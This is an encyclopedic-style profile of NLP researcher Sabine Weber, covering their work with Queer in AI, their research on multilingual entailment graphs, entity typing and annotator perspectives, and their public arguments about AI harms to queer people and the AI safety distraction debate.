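# Sabine Weber: natural language processing researcher and Queer in AI organizer

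## Education, posts and organizing with Queer in AI

Sabine Weber is a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, in Germany, and a core organizer of Queer in AI, a volunteer-run organization of queer (LGBTQIA+) people who work in or study artificial intelligence (AI). Weber's field is natural language processing (NLP), which builds systems to analyse, translate and produce human language. Its applications include machine translation, speech recognition, chatbots and filters that look for hate speech on social media. Weber's recent work includes research on how such systems treat queer people. This question matters more as NLP is used in hiring, law and healthcare, the areas that Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) name at the start of *Queer NLP*, a survey of the research literature.

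Weber is a postdoctoral researcher in the Bamberg NLP Group. The University of Bamberg's staff page *Dr. Sabine Weber* lists their specialities as domain adaptation, multilinguality and robustness. Domain adaptation means getting a model trained on one kind of text, such as news reports, to work on another, such as medical notes. A robust model keeps working when the input differs from what its developers expected. The page also mentions an interest in making models easier to explain and in the effects of NLP on society. Its publication list includes a paper from a June 2026 conference, so the description is recent.

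### From Berlin to Edinburgh to Bamberg

Weber holds a B.Sc. and an M.Sc. in computer engineering from the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and a B.A. in Slavic languages from the Humboldt University of Berlin. The staff page has no dates for these degrees.

Weber's earliest listed papers, both from 2018, deal with working out what a word refers to. Ankit Srivastava, Weber and others compared English and German models for coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. That paper stems from a conference in Berlin in September 2017. With Johannes Fähndrich and Hannes Kanthak, Weber also worked on Winograd schemas, sentences in which grammar alone cannot settle what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", it means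 the suitcase. People work this out without noticing because they know about trophies and suitcases. The three tried marker passing, which sends markers along the links of a network of concepts. In later work, Weber and colleagues discuss coreference resolution as a task in which systems misgender people or fail to link a person's name to their pronouns.

Weber then did a doctorate in computer science at the University of Edinburgh, working on multilingual entailment detection, language adaptation and knowledge graphs. One statement entails another when the truth of the first makes the second true or very likely. The first paper from this period is Weber and Steedman (2019), *Construction and Alignment of Multilingual Entailment Graphs for Semantic Inference*, a short report on work in progress with English and German news text. Weber presented the research in Florence at the Widening NLP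 workshop, which is part of an effort to bring underrepresented groups into the field. Four more papers on inference and labelling names had come out by 2022.

Neither the staff page nor Weber's profile on the Queer in AI website gives the thesis title, the supervisors' names or the year of the degree. Mark Steedman co-wrote all five papers from 2019 to 2022, but this does not prove that he supervised the doctorate. The degree can be dated only roughly. Weber was still a doctoral student in April 2021. The undated Queer in AI page says they "just finished" the doctorate, and another organizer on the same page was then preparing a workshop for a conference in 2022.

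Weber's employment straight after Edinburgh is also unclear. When they appeared on The Globe and Mail's podcast *Silicon Valley’s “Gay-I” problem* in June 2024, the host introduced them as a computer scientist and an organizer with Queer in AI and named no employer. By May 2025 they listed Bamberg as their affiliation. They have worked there mainly with Lynn Greschner and Roman Klinger on how readers judge emotions and arguments in texts.

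### How Queer in AI works

Queer in AI began with an informal meetup in 2017 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), a case study by several dozen of the group's organizers, gives the fullest history. Weber is not a named author. The organizers may flatter their own group, but a large part of the study covers what the group does badly.

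The founders wanted to make AI research a place where queer people feel safe and welcome, and to draw the field's attention to queer issues. In the group's 2021–22 survey of 252 people, 77% named a lack of community as an obstacle to entering AI, and 74% named a lack of role models. People who join such a group may be more likely than others to have felt a lack of community, so the figures describe the group's members and can't be generalized to all queer researchers.

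Another argument concerns the technology itself. *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), which describes the group's programmes, presents a community of queer scientists as the basis for expert criticism of AI systems and for designing them with the people they affect. Ovalle and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine, where the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental illness until 1973 and changed course under pressure from queer activists. They suggest that a profession with more queer people in it might have done less damage. The parallel supports having more queer people in AI. Weber has said a good deal in public about the harder question of whether those people can then change what a company builds.

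For its first two years, the group had a president and officers. It then dropped these roles, partly because no small set of people could represent such a varied community, and partly because well-known queer activists attract harassment. Since then, most of the work has happened openly on the messaging platform Slack, where requests for help with a workshop appear in the same channel as jokes and pictures of pets. At the time of the case study, only four of the 49 active channels were private, and those handled personal data. Any member could read the discussions about organizing and join in. The online community grew from over 500 people in 2021 to about 870 in 2023, across more than 47 countries.

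Queer in AI still has some hierarchy, which helps explain Weber's title of core organizer. Core organizers are volunteers with long experience of running things for the group, and they usually qualify by having been active throughout the preceding year. They train newcomers, preserve knowledge of how the group works, and make the rare decisions that members cannot discuss openly because they involve personal information. The group also has diversity, equity and inclusion admins, who are paid contractors doing administrative work for a fixed term of one year. Ovalle and colleagues concede that core organizers hold "considerable power" over the group's direction, that newcomers may find this hard to see, and that they have no solution yet. Weber's title therefore reflects sustained work and a say in the group's direction, but it does not make them its head or spokesperson.

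Members mostly see Queer in AI's work through its events. The group held 13 workshops and 35 socials at AI conferences between 2017 and 2022, growing from one social in the first year to five workshops and seven socials in the last. Workshops include talks, panels and research presentations, while socials are for meeting people. The organizers are usually members who already plan to attend the conference, and the group encourages junior members to lead with support from an experienced organizer. In the group's survey, queer attendees rated how welcome they felt at its workshops at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with members' rating of 3.38 for AI conferences in general.

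Queer in AI's most expensive programme helps people pay for graduate school applications. Fees, compulsory tests and transcripts can cost an applicant more than $1,000 in one round, and queer applicants are less able than most to rely on their families for the money. Over three application seasons, the group gave about $128,000 to 160 people. It asks for little paperwork and does not try to decide who deserves the money. Of the 46 recipients who answered a survey, 40% said the aid had kept them from skipping groceries or bills. But the organizers are uneasy about the programme because the money ends up with wealthy universities and the testing industry.

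Queer in AI has also tried to change how conferences are run. When conferences moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic, some registration forms required legal names, which could expose a trans person's former name to everyone present, and some chat software blocked words like "queer" and "lesbian". The organizers wrote a guide to better practice, but they say few conferences have adopted it. Together with another working group, they also pressed publishers to let authors replace their former names on old papers, and most AI venues now have a procedure for this. They built a program that checks a manuscript's references for outdated names, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP, has made it part of its publishing system.

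All this cost about $100,000 in 2022. Corporate sponsors supplied $78,000, roughly four fifths of that year's income, in return for benefits such as recruiting booths and access to the CVs of members who agreed to share them. Relying on this money is awkward for a group that criticizes the industry. In 2021 Queer in AI and its sister organization Black in AI jointly decided to drop Google as a sponsor, which cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year. It has turned down other sponsors too, but its members are mostly students or early in their careers and cannot replace such sums with donations.

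Ovalle and colleagues list further weaknesses: everything happens in English, meetings suit European and American time zones, and unpaid work favours people who can afford to do it. Several past organizers described exhaustion and anxiety. Weber has volunteered under these conditions for years, alongside a research job.

### Weber's part in it

In April 2021, in their first dated role, Weber hosted two online socials at EACL, the conference of the ACL's European chapter. Weber was then a doctoral student, and their co-host, Emi Baylor, was a master's student at McGill University in Canada. The conference's listing, EACL's *Queer in AI* (2021), includes only their two names. According to the invitation from Queer in AI (2021), the plan was half an hour of short talks, then an hour of conversation in small groups, on a platform where participants move about a virtual room. People could attend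 without paying for the conference. Recording was forbidden, and a buddy scheme paired each newcomer with another queer person for the whole conference.

The guest speakers included Sarah Chander, who led work on AI and discrimination at the digital rights network EDRi, and Allison Parrish, a programmer and poet who has published a book of computer-generated poems. Chander spoke about civil society groups' attempts to influence AI legislation. Weber's Queer in AI profile lists a similar mix of interests: multilingual NLP, AI ethics, science communication and art.

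Two months later Weber was one of the social chairs of NAACL, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter, and this role in the conference's own organization gave them a larger audience. NAACL's *Social Programs* (2021) lists Weber as chair and moderator of a panel on 7 June about inclusivity in conferences, while other volunteers ran the Queer in AI socials and a mentoring session for undergraduates. The panel brought together people from Queer in AI, Black in AI, LatinX in AI and the disability community. According to NAACL's announcement, *Inclusivity in Conferences* (2021), going online could have opened research to people unable to travel, but high prices and inaccessible platforms kept the old barriers in place. The panel therefore discussed fees that vary with income or country, ways to pay, and how organizers announce deadlines. People who had not registered could watch on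 YouTube.

Fees that a well-funded laboratory can easily pay keep some researchers from attending conferences. Ovalle and colleagues found that 88% of Queer in AI members who had missed a conference for lack of money were people of colour, indigenous, transgender, neurodivergent or disabled.

As a doctoral student, Weber also presented Queer in AI to people outside the group, in a seminar for the Edinburgh University Staff Pride Network. The audience did not need to know anything about AI. According to the invitation, AI systems touch every part of life, so everyone has a reason to care who is trying to change how developers make them. The recording is free for anyone to reuse under an open licence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Queer in AI*. It is undated, but the speaker's biography is nearly word for word the one from the socials of April 2021, down to Weber "being annoyed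 about the lack of multilingual tools", so the seminar probably took place around then.

Weber came closest to explaining how their organizing and research fit together in a talk from their fourth year as a doctoral student. The talk, *How to save the world and forward your career in 5 easy steps*, was part of a "women in NLP" series in which researchers shared experience and advice with an open audience. In the abstract, Weber starts with the difficulty of "holding one or several marginalized identities in a male-dominated workspace" and promises to describe how outreach, mentorship and grassroots organizing shaped their experience as a doctoral student, and what everyone could do to make NLP more accessible and welcoming. The joking title also implies that this kind of work need not hurt a career.

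The talk's abstract is the best evidence there is for how Weber came to AI ethics, but it is limited. It lists the activities but leaves what they changed for the talk itself. It mentions no event, teacher or book that turned Weber towards the subject, and it doesn't connect the organizing with a choice of research topic. Every title on Weber's publication list from 2018 to 2022 is technical, and none concerns queer people or the social effects of AI. Yet the profile written just after the doctorate already includes AI ethics among their interests. The concern seems to have appeared in Weber's organizing some years before it appeared in their papers. It is unclear whether the organizing caused the concern or Weber joined because they already had it.

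Weber has written for Queer in AI's blog since 2023. They told The Globe and Mail that large companies had booked them to speak at two Pride events in June 2024. In 2025 they published *Can We Build AI That Does Not Harm Queer People?*, a column for general readers in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In a small part of the column, two developers at a fictional company join Queer in AI's Slack, where members point them to reading and workshops. This is a fair but optimistic picture of what the group offers outsiders.

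Weber's most substantial organizing role on record is as one of nine chairs of the Queer in AI workshop held alongside NAACL on 4 May 2025. For the first time, the group's workshop at a computational linguistics conference had archival proceedings. Accepted papers enter the ACL Anthology, the field's permanent library, where others can find and cite them. This matters for students who have to show publications. In the introduction to the volume, the organizers give a surge of research on queer people and NLP as their reason for the change (Queer in AI, 2025). The organizers accepted five papers for the proceedings and three more for presentation only. One of the five examines how language models respond to queer language, and another deals with dehumanization in sexual conversations with ChatGPT.

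The introduction dates the workshop series at ACL conferences back to 2019. That seems too early, since Ovalle and colleagues count the events at ACL and NAACL that year as socials and place the group's first workshop at an NLP conference in 2021. The catalogue entry for the 2025 proceedings, Queer in AI (2025), lists eight editors, who are all of the chairs except Weber. Weber therefore contributed to the event in some way other than editing the volume, but the committee list does not break the work down further.

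The group has stayed active since, with other people leading its events. Claas Voelcker and Michelle Lin hosted a social at a large machine learning conference in July 2025, according to ICML's *Queer in AI*, and Franziska Sofia Hafner opened an event that December, according to NeurIPS's *Introduction to Queer in AI* (2025). The Bamberg page still lists Weber as a core organizer, and since organizers rotate, Weber's absence from a programme is not a sign that they have left.

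In 2026 their organizing and research have overlapped. Weber is first author of the *Queer NLP* survey, which appeared in February with 18 co-authors, five of whom list Queer in AI as an affiliation. Three of the 18, Arjun Subramonian, Yanan Long and Ankush Gupta, had chaired the 2025 workshop with Weber, and a fourth, Joshua Tint, had published a paper there. *Sounds Queer* (Weber and McLeod, 2026), a study of how AI-generated songs represent queer people, appeared in June at a Montreal conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

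## Research on inference across languages and on how readers judge texts

Weber's doctoral research dealt with differences in wording between questions and the texts that answer them. For example, someone might ask a computer who owns Yahoo when the only relevant sentence in its news collection is "Verizon acquired Yahoo in 2016." People see the answer at once, but a program that searches for the word "owns" finds nothing unless it has a rule that acquiring a company means owning it. Weber and Steedman started from this example in 2019 and added that the question and the only text that answers it may be in different languages.

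Many of these rules work in one direction only. If Verizon bought Yahoo, it owns Yahoo, but an owner may have inherited the property. Negation reverses the direction, so a company that doesn't own Yahoo hasn't bought it, unless it has since sold it. Steedman's lecture slides, *Linguistic Semantics and Contemporary NLI* (2020), list seven phrasings that bear on whether Verizon bought Yahoo, from "Verizon managed to buy Yahoo" to "Yahoo may be sold to Verizon". No labelled examples existed to teach a program all this, so the Edinburgh group looked for the rules in ordinary news text.

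### How an entailment graph works

An entailment graph is a network of predicates, such as "buy" and "own", with arrows showing which follow from which. To build one, a program works out the grammar of each sentence and extracts a predicate with its two arguments. From one German sentence, Weber's program extracted "besuchen" (visit) with the arguments "Angela Merkel" and "Staatsoper" (state opera house). The program then gives each argument a type, such as person or location, because a verb's meaning can depend on the types of its arguments. "Trigger", for example, has one meaning with a government agency and an event, and another with a living thing and a disease. The program puts predicates with the same argument types in the same part of the graph.

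The program then scores pairs of predicates by how often they are reported of the same people or things. Steedman uses Barack Obama as an example. If newspapers report that someone was elected to an office, they very probably also report that the person ran for it. The reverse doesn't hold, because many candidates lose. The program therefore gives a high score to the inference from "was elected to" to "ran for" and a low score to the reverse inference.

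These scores are rough, partly because writers leave out what readers can work out for themselves. In Steedman's illustration, "buy" implies "acquire" with a score of 0.9 and "acquire" implies "own" with 0.8, but "buy" implies "own" with only 0.4. If the program simply kept every arrow above 0.5, it would wrongly discard the one from "buy" to "own". To prevent this, a rule requires that if the graph contains the arrows from "buy" to "acquire" and from "acquire" to "own", it must also contain the one from "buy" to "own". The rule also helps to remove weak arrows that no chain of other arrows supports.

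Jonathan Berant and colleagues had built graphs under this strict rule, but their exact method could not handle more than about 100 predicates. Weber used a later method by Javad Hosseini, Steedman and others, which replaces the strict rule with two softer constraints. One shares evidence between parts of the graph, so that strong support for an implication with one pair of argument types also gives it some support with related types. The other favours graphs in which predicates that imply each other, such as "buy" and "purchase", have the same arrows to and from all other predicates. This method can handle more than 100,000 predicates.

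Steedman's group tested its graphs mainly on the Levy-Holt dataset, about 18,400 pairs of statements that crowd workers had marked for whether one implied the other. The group scored each graph from 0 to 1 by how many true implications it found while more than half of its answers were right. The two pressures and the sharing of evidence across types more than doubled the English graph's score, from 0.076 to 0.165. Of the missed implications the group examined, 93% were due to thin evidence in the news. For instance, the graph had no link from lying at the foot of mountains to being near them. Text in other languages was one possible source of more evidence.

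### From English to German and Chinese

Weber and Steedman built English and German graphs from news articles that were not translations of each other, and then had to match the German predicates to the English ones. To do this, they used names that refer to the same thing in both languages, such as Angela Merkel. If "besuchen" and "visit" connect many of the same people and places, they probably mean the same thing. They fed all the English and German facts into a program that gives every name and predicate a position in an abstract space. Each name they had matched across the languages got a single position, which drew the German and English predicates used with it closer together.

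They could link only about 20% of the named entities in the corpus to DBpedia, a public database drawn from Wikipedia, which limited the connection between the two languages. German paraphrase clusters, a step towards the full graph, did 2.7% better than random guessing on a general inference test that was poorly suited to the purpose. On 1,946 translated pairs from the dataset behind Levy-Holt, the method did 5.6% better than random. These modest results show only that there is some signal, and neither test measured how well the two languages had been aligned.

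German also lacked good tools for the typing step, and Weber wrote two papers about this in 2021, each as the first of two authors. Both use a standard two-level set of 112 types, in which a broad type such as "person" can have subtypes such as "politician". Existing systems labelled names such as "Barack Obama" well but struggled with ordinary nouns such as "ex-president", because their training data contained only names.

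To fill the gap, Weber and Steedman (2021), in *Fine-grained General Entity Typing in German using GermaNet*, used GermaNet, a dictionary-like network that links German nouns to broader ones. They matched the 112 types to GermaNet entries by hand. A program could then look up any noun in a Wikipedia sentence, follow the links to broader terms, and assign the type it found along the way. They discarded nouns whose different meanings led to conflicting types, about 41% of the input.

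With 40,000 of these sentences added to 200,000 sentences about names, accuracy on the broad types of ordinary nouns rose from 57% to 67%, while accuracy on names fell from 74% to 73%. (The "10%" and "1%" in the paper's abstract are percentage points.) On the finer types the gain was only about five points, to 30%. Adding more than 60,000 generated sentences made the results worse. When Weber and Steedman checked 100 generated sentences, 35 had wrong labels, and they concluded that the model had begun to learn the mistakes. Even so, the trained model beat a plain GermaNet lookup, which got 48% of the broad types right. Weber and Steedman suspect that the model had learned to use the surrounding sentence, which a lookup ignores.

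The other 2021 paper reports a negative result and was published at a workshop for such results. In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer is a Hard Baseline to Beat*, Weber and Steedman (2021) compared two ways of building a German typing system without labelling German by hand. In annotation projection, a model labels the English half of a translated text, a program copies each label to the matching German words, and a new model trains on the German. Zero-shot transfer trains a model on labelled English and applies it directly to German. This can work because the underlying language model, XLM-RoBERTa, represents words from many languages in one shared space.

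Weber and Steedman made three German test sets: 563 translated and corrected sentences, 500 hand-labelled sentences from Wikipedia, and 135 sentences in which they had replaced names like "Präsident Nixon" with German ones like "Bundeskanzler Kohl". They report that zero-shot transfer, which takes less work than projection, beat it on all three. Zero-shot transfer also scored slightly higher on the German names than on the names they had replaced.

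Projection did worse than direct transfer mainly on the finer types. Fine labels made up 40% of the original English data but only 22% of the labels the English model assigned, and the projected German data had the same shortage. Doubling the amount of projected data made up for the missing fine labels but did not close the gap in performance, so the quality of the labels probably mattered as well. English and German are also closely related and both have plenty of text online, which favours direct transfer. The result is a good reason to try direct transfer first for such a pair, since it takes less work, but it is weak evidence about languages that are distantly related or have little text.

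The best support for the cross-language idea came from the Chinese graph. In *Cross-lingual Inference with A Chinese Entailment Graph*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2022) built it from 313,718 news articles. Weber was the second of five authors. Much of the work went into extracting relations from sentences. Chinese often uses the particle "de" where English has "of", and in a sentence meaning "pharyngitis becomes the cause of fever", the main clause alone yields only "pharyngitis becomes cause". Their program also extracted the useful relation between pharyngitis and fever. The finished graph had about 363,000 predicates, slightly more than its English counterpart, though it was built from little more than half as many articles.

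They tested it on a machine translation of Levy-Holt, this time with scores out of 100:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Similarity according to BERT, an early language model | 3.2 |
| Chinese graph without entity types | 7.0 |
| Chinese graph | 9.4 |
| English graph built by the same method | 16.5 |
| Average of the Chinese and English graphs | 22.1 |

The Chinese graph was weaker by itself, partly because more than a quarter of the translated pairs did not yield usable Chinese relations. Yet adding it to the English graph raised the score by more than five points. To test whether this gain came only from using more news, Li and colleagues translated the Chinese articles into English and built a single larger English graph, which scored only 17.8. To test whether translation was helping by merging synonyms, they also translated the test questions into Chinese and back, which raised the score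 by only a point. The 2019 paper had left open whether a second language contributes anything of its own or the stronger graph only makes up for the weaker one. These results indicate that the second language does contribute. The row without types also shows why Weber's typing work mattered to the larger project.

### A test of one-way inference

By 2022, language models seemed to be catching up on this task without any graph. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, by Li, Hosseini, Weber and Steedman (2022), examines whether the models had learned the direction of an implication or only that two phrases are related. For example, shopping in IKEA implies going to IKEA, but someone may go there for other reasons.

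On the part of Levy-Holt meant to test direction, the language model RoBERTa scored 82.9, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The four researchers then hid the first statement of each pair and trained the model on the second alone. Judging whether one statement follows from another requires seeing both, so the model should have scored near 0. It scored 48.9 because the wording of the test items revealed many of the answers.

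The team's replacement, BoOQA (Boolean Open QA), consists of yes-or-no questions about the news in English and Chinese. They took statements about pairs of names that often appeared together within a three-day window, such as "John goes to IKEA". For each statement, they created up to two false versions with a more specific predicate that no article in the window supported, such as "John drives to IKEA". A system has to judge whether each statement is true from other sentences about the same pair. The English test set has about 58,500 statements.

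RoBERTa, trained on Levy-Holt, scored 25.6 on English BoOQA. A version trained with every prompt also reversed, so that it could not learn the direction of the implications, scored 26.2. Training on direction had therefore not improved the model's score. The three English entailment graphs scored between 26.8 and 34.5, and the best two were trained without any labelled pairs. But the graphs had no information on many predicates, and their accuracy fell quickly as they answered more questions. The test may have favoured the graphs, because both were built from news text. A human check found that a little over 85% of the test's labels were right.

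These results come from BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. The team lacked the computing power to test even GPT-3. Models in 2026 are far larger and far better at reasoning, and a chatbot can now answer the Yahoo question without a separate graph of predicates. The BoOQA scores show what two early models learned from about 4,400 training pairs, and are not evidence about current models. Hiding half the question is still a useful check, because in any test, part of a question can give away the answer.

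### What readers bring to a text

The tests described so far all assume that each item has one right answer, but at Bamberg, Weber has also worked on judgements where people reasonably differ, such as whether a message is rude, what its writer felt, or whether an argument convinces. Perspectivism is the approach of treating such disagreement as information instead of averaging it away. The University of Hamburg announced a talk by Weber in April 2025 called "No Text Without Context", on perspectivist approaches to emotion.

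The link between that title and the doctorate, in which a verb's meaning depended on its arguments, is thin. Colleagues at Bamberg note, though, that researchers have applied perspectivism to inference and named entity recognition, tasks close to Weber's earlier ones. The ACL Anthology author page *Sabine Weber* also lists a 2025 paper with Johannes Schäfer and Roman Klinger on adapting emotional story generation from English to German, which combines the earlier interest in languages with the newer one in emotion. A change of research group may explain the rest of the shift in topics, since Klinger co-wrote all the Bamberg papers discussed here and Steedman co-wrote all the Edinburgh ones.

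Developers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) instead of people to label text, so it matters whose judgements the models' labels resemble. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) tests this by comparing ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human ratings of 1,500 texts for offensiveness and 3,717 for politeness. Each text had three human ratings on a five-point scale. Weber is eleventh of the paper's twelve authors, and it appeared at the ACL's main conference in 2025.

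Both models' ratings differed more from those of Black annotators than from those of white annotators, by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. The difference on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. The team found no significant effect of gender. These differences are small on a five-point scale, and demographics explained little of the gap between the models' ratings and people's. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that neither model has a clear default persona.

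They also told the models to answer as a person of a given gender, race, age, occupation and education. As a control, they added irrelevant details to other prompts, such as a zodiac sign or a house number. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings changed most when the prompt described a non-binary person, by 0.29 points, compared with 0.18 for a man and 0.20 for a woman. The 0.29 figure comes from 124 cases, and neither Claude nor the politeness task showed the same pattern. The irrelevant details sometimes changed the ratings more than the demographic ones did, but the team argues that only the demographic shifts followed a pattern. The study used two models and ran each experiment once, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The finding about whose ratings the models match is firmer, because it doesn't depend on role-play.

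*Less Is More?* (Weber, Greschner and Klinger, 2026) tested whether readers agree more about the emotion in a text when they know more about its author. The study used 250 texts and 500 annotators. One group saw each text with demographic information about its author, and the other saw the text alone. The information did not bring annotators closer to each other or to the label that counted as correct, except on texts where it was unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative. Annotators also did better when the correct emotion fitted a gender stereotype, which suggests that some relied on stereotypes to guess. LLMs given the same task showed similar results.

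Arguments raise a related problem, since people may judge the speaker as well as the case. Lynn Greschner, Weber and Klinger collected data for studying this in *Trust Me, I Can Convince You* (2025). In their example, a proposal to ban plastic bottles may frighten a worker in the bottle industry and so convince them less, whatever its merits. Participants role-played encountering an argument much as they might in life. They reported what they felt and why, how convincing they found the argument, and what they imagined its author was like. They also described their own personality and background. The resulting collection, ContArgA, has 4,000 annotations. Participants tended to find an argument more convincing when they felt trust and less convincing when they felt anger. Familiarity with the argument was particularly important.

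Weber then led *Says Who?* (Weber, Greschner and Klinger, 2026), a study of how readers imagine an argument's author. It used the ContArgA annotations of the author's level of education and "Big Five" personality traits, five broad dimensions common in psychology that include extraversion and agreeableness. Readers who agreed with an argument's position tended to picture its author as similar to themselves. The education and personality they imagined were also associated with how convincing they found the argument.

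This correlation could run either way. A reader may trust an argument because its author seems educated, or assume the author is educated because the argument is good. The same person judged both the text and its author, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Weber and colleagues also asked four LLMs to describe the authors, and the models did not reproduce the readers' judgements. A smaller model based on RoBERTa could use the correlation when its training included how convincing readers had found each argument.

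## Public arguments about AI harm, AI safety and ownership

Weber's papers claim little beyond what their experiments measured. Weber's broader claims about AI come mainly from two statements for general audiences, an interview on The Globe and Mail's podcast, released on 28 June 2024, and the May 2025 column in Communications of the ACM. In both, Weber explains why AI systems so often fail queer people and doubts that the companies selling them will fix this. In the column, Weber also takes a side in debates about AI safety, the field that aims to keep advanced AI under human control, and about alignment training, which steers a model's outputs towards what its makers want.

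### How the harm gets in

A machine learning system learns statistical patterns from many examples. In the interview with The Globe and Mail, Weber compared this to sorting music. A program gets better at telling pop, rock and jazz apart as people tag more songs by genre. Queer people make up 10 to 20% of the population by the estimates Weber gave, so even a collection that mirrored society perfectly would contain relatively few examples of them.

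Many of those few examples are also hostile or pornographic. Developers gathered early image collections from the web with little oversight, and many of the pictures tagged as trans people came from pornography sites, so the resulting image generators sexualized trans people. If most writers in a text collection use "gay" as an insult, a model will learn it as an insult. Data collectors often miss friendlier material because they favour large media outlets over small queer blogs and use swear-word filters that block words like "queer".

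The point about "gay" is simplified, since language models also learn from the surrounding words and need not give a word one fixed meaning. But the general pattern is not limited to queer people. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined openly published training datasets and reports that African American Language is often both scarce and misrepresented in them. Developers can reduce hostility by deleting examples, but this makes the scarcity worse.

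Weber divided the recent history of these systems into three stages. At first they produced degrading output. Companies then blocked the subject, so a chatbot would define "straight" but refuse to explain "gay". By mid-2024 the image generator Midjourney was producing polished, stereotyped images of slim, tanned people in their mid-twenties with rainbow flags and, repeatedly, the same purple or pink haircut. Weber also informally tested ChatGPT's stories about a queer character and found them similarly uniform.

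Weber assumed that developers had erased the degrading material and replaced it with the stereotype. That is a guess about work done inside companies. A model trained on many advertising photographs might produce the same pictures without anyone intending it. Weber's explanation of why the stereotype is so visual is stronger. An image generator has only pictures and tags, so it represents queerness as something visible, whereas people learn that they can't tell someone's sexuality by looking. Weber wanted a model that would include rainbow flags in pictures of a Pride parade but not in every picture of a queer person.

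Some harm arises because designers build systems on the assumption that there are two genders, set at birth, and that a person's name never changes. Scarce data doesn't cause this harm. For example, adding more photographs of trans people would not fix a database that has no way to change a name.

### ExampleCorp

Most of the Communications of the ACM column is a story about ExampleCorp, an invented company whose text-to-image system makes personalized advertisements. Before Pride month, its clients want to show their products in the homes of queer couples. They type prompts such as "Lesbians at breakfast" and get homophobic caricatures. Weber notes that researchers have documented real image generators behaving this way.

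The developers first block every prompt that contains a queer identity term. Then they search the training data and find that many of the pictures came from homophobic forums and pornography pages. Deleting these stops the caricatures, but so few pictures of queer people remain that advertisements showing them look much worse than the others. The company tells clients to type "Two women at breakfast" instead. It also buys stock photographs and pays crowd workers to label them, which helps a little, but by then its reputation has suffered.

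ExampleCorp then invites a local queer organization to run a workshop, and together they write new criteria for designing and testing products. A few months later, another team plans a tool that translates subtitles in real time. One developer wonders how it will handle a non-binary character in Italian, which has no established gender-neutral pronouns. After talking to researchers, the team lets users choose whether the tool avoids gendered pronouns, adds a special mark or uses new word endings. This takes longer to build, but the company advertises it as an advantage over competitors, and the team learns from users' choices which solutions they prefer.

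Managers also notice that they have mostly hired straight white men from their own university. They start advertising jobs through Queer in AI and similar groups, and come to see an applicant's activism as an asset.

Then two developers suggest that the company stop generating pictures for Pride month and refer clients to queer modelling agencies. They also wonder whether it should do something for the people whose pictures it took without permission or payment. Weber expects management to reject any such idea that threatens profits, and gives other examples of the same conflict. Letting users state their own gender, instead of predicting it from their behaviour, would make targeted advertising harder. Silencing hate speech might make users happier, but they would spend less time on the app.

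Weber ends by describing three ways to build queer-friendly systems: "post hoc haphazard adjustments", "sensitive and value-driven design" and "community co-creation". The blocked words and hurried photo purchases are examples of the first, and the subtitle tool is an example of the second. Weber sees the third mostly in open-source projects and grassroots groups rather than companies, because a company can pay queer people to check a system for bias without giving them the power to veto it.

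ExampleCorp is invented, so the story can't show how real firms behave, and Weber admits being unsure whether the company is realistic. The story is most useful for its account of incentives. Management pays for the better subtitle tool because it fears another scandal, and the tool becomes a selling point. The modelling agencies would have replaced the product altogether.

### Present harm and future harm

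At the start of the Communications of the ACM column, Weber describes AI safety as contentious. Some prominent figures warn that destructive general AI is coming, while others dismiss the warning as marketing. Weber quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who argued that talk of rogue AI shifts accountability away from corporations. Weber argues that a focus on potential future harm from ever more powerful systems "distracts from harm that is already happening today", but does not say that the future dangers are unreal or offer evidence of the distraction.

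Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the reasoning behind such claims in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The argument is that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely catastrophes leaves less for people AI already harms, many of whom are from marginalized groups.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested this as a claim about public attention. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated AI's possible effects.

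The catastrophe stories made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and job losses, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, the catastrophe stories lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. This was consistent with Weber's view but fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

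Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI safety, took the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he argued that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about others too. Gilardi was more cautious, saying only that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'" in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. A study of responses to a few headlines can't measure the effects of years of coverage or how governments and funders divide their budgets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, regulation and expertise as an open question.

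In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the institutional version of the argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. They find little support for any of them. For instance, they argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment better, and they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so the paper is a reply from one side of the dispute.

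Swoboda and colleagues do grant that some trade-offs are real. Their example is removing bias and toxicity from training data, which is close to what Weber asks developers to do. This might help with present harms but do nothing about existential ones.

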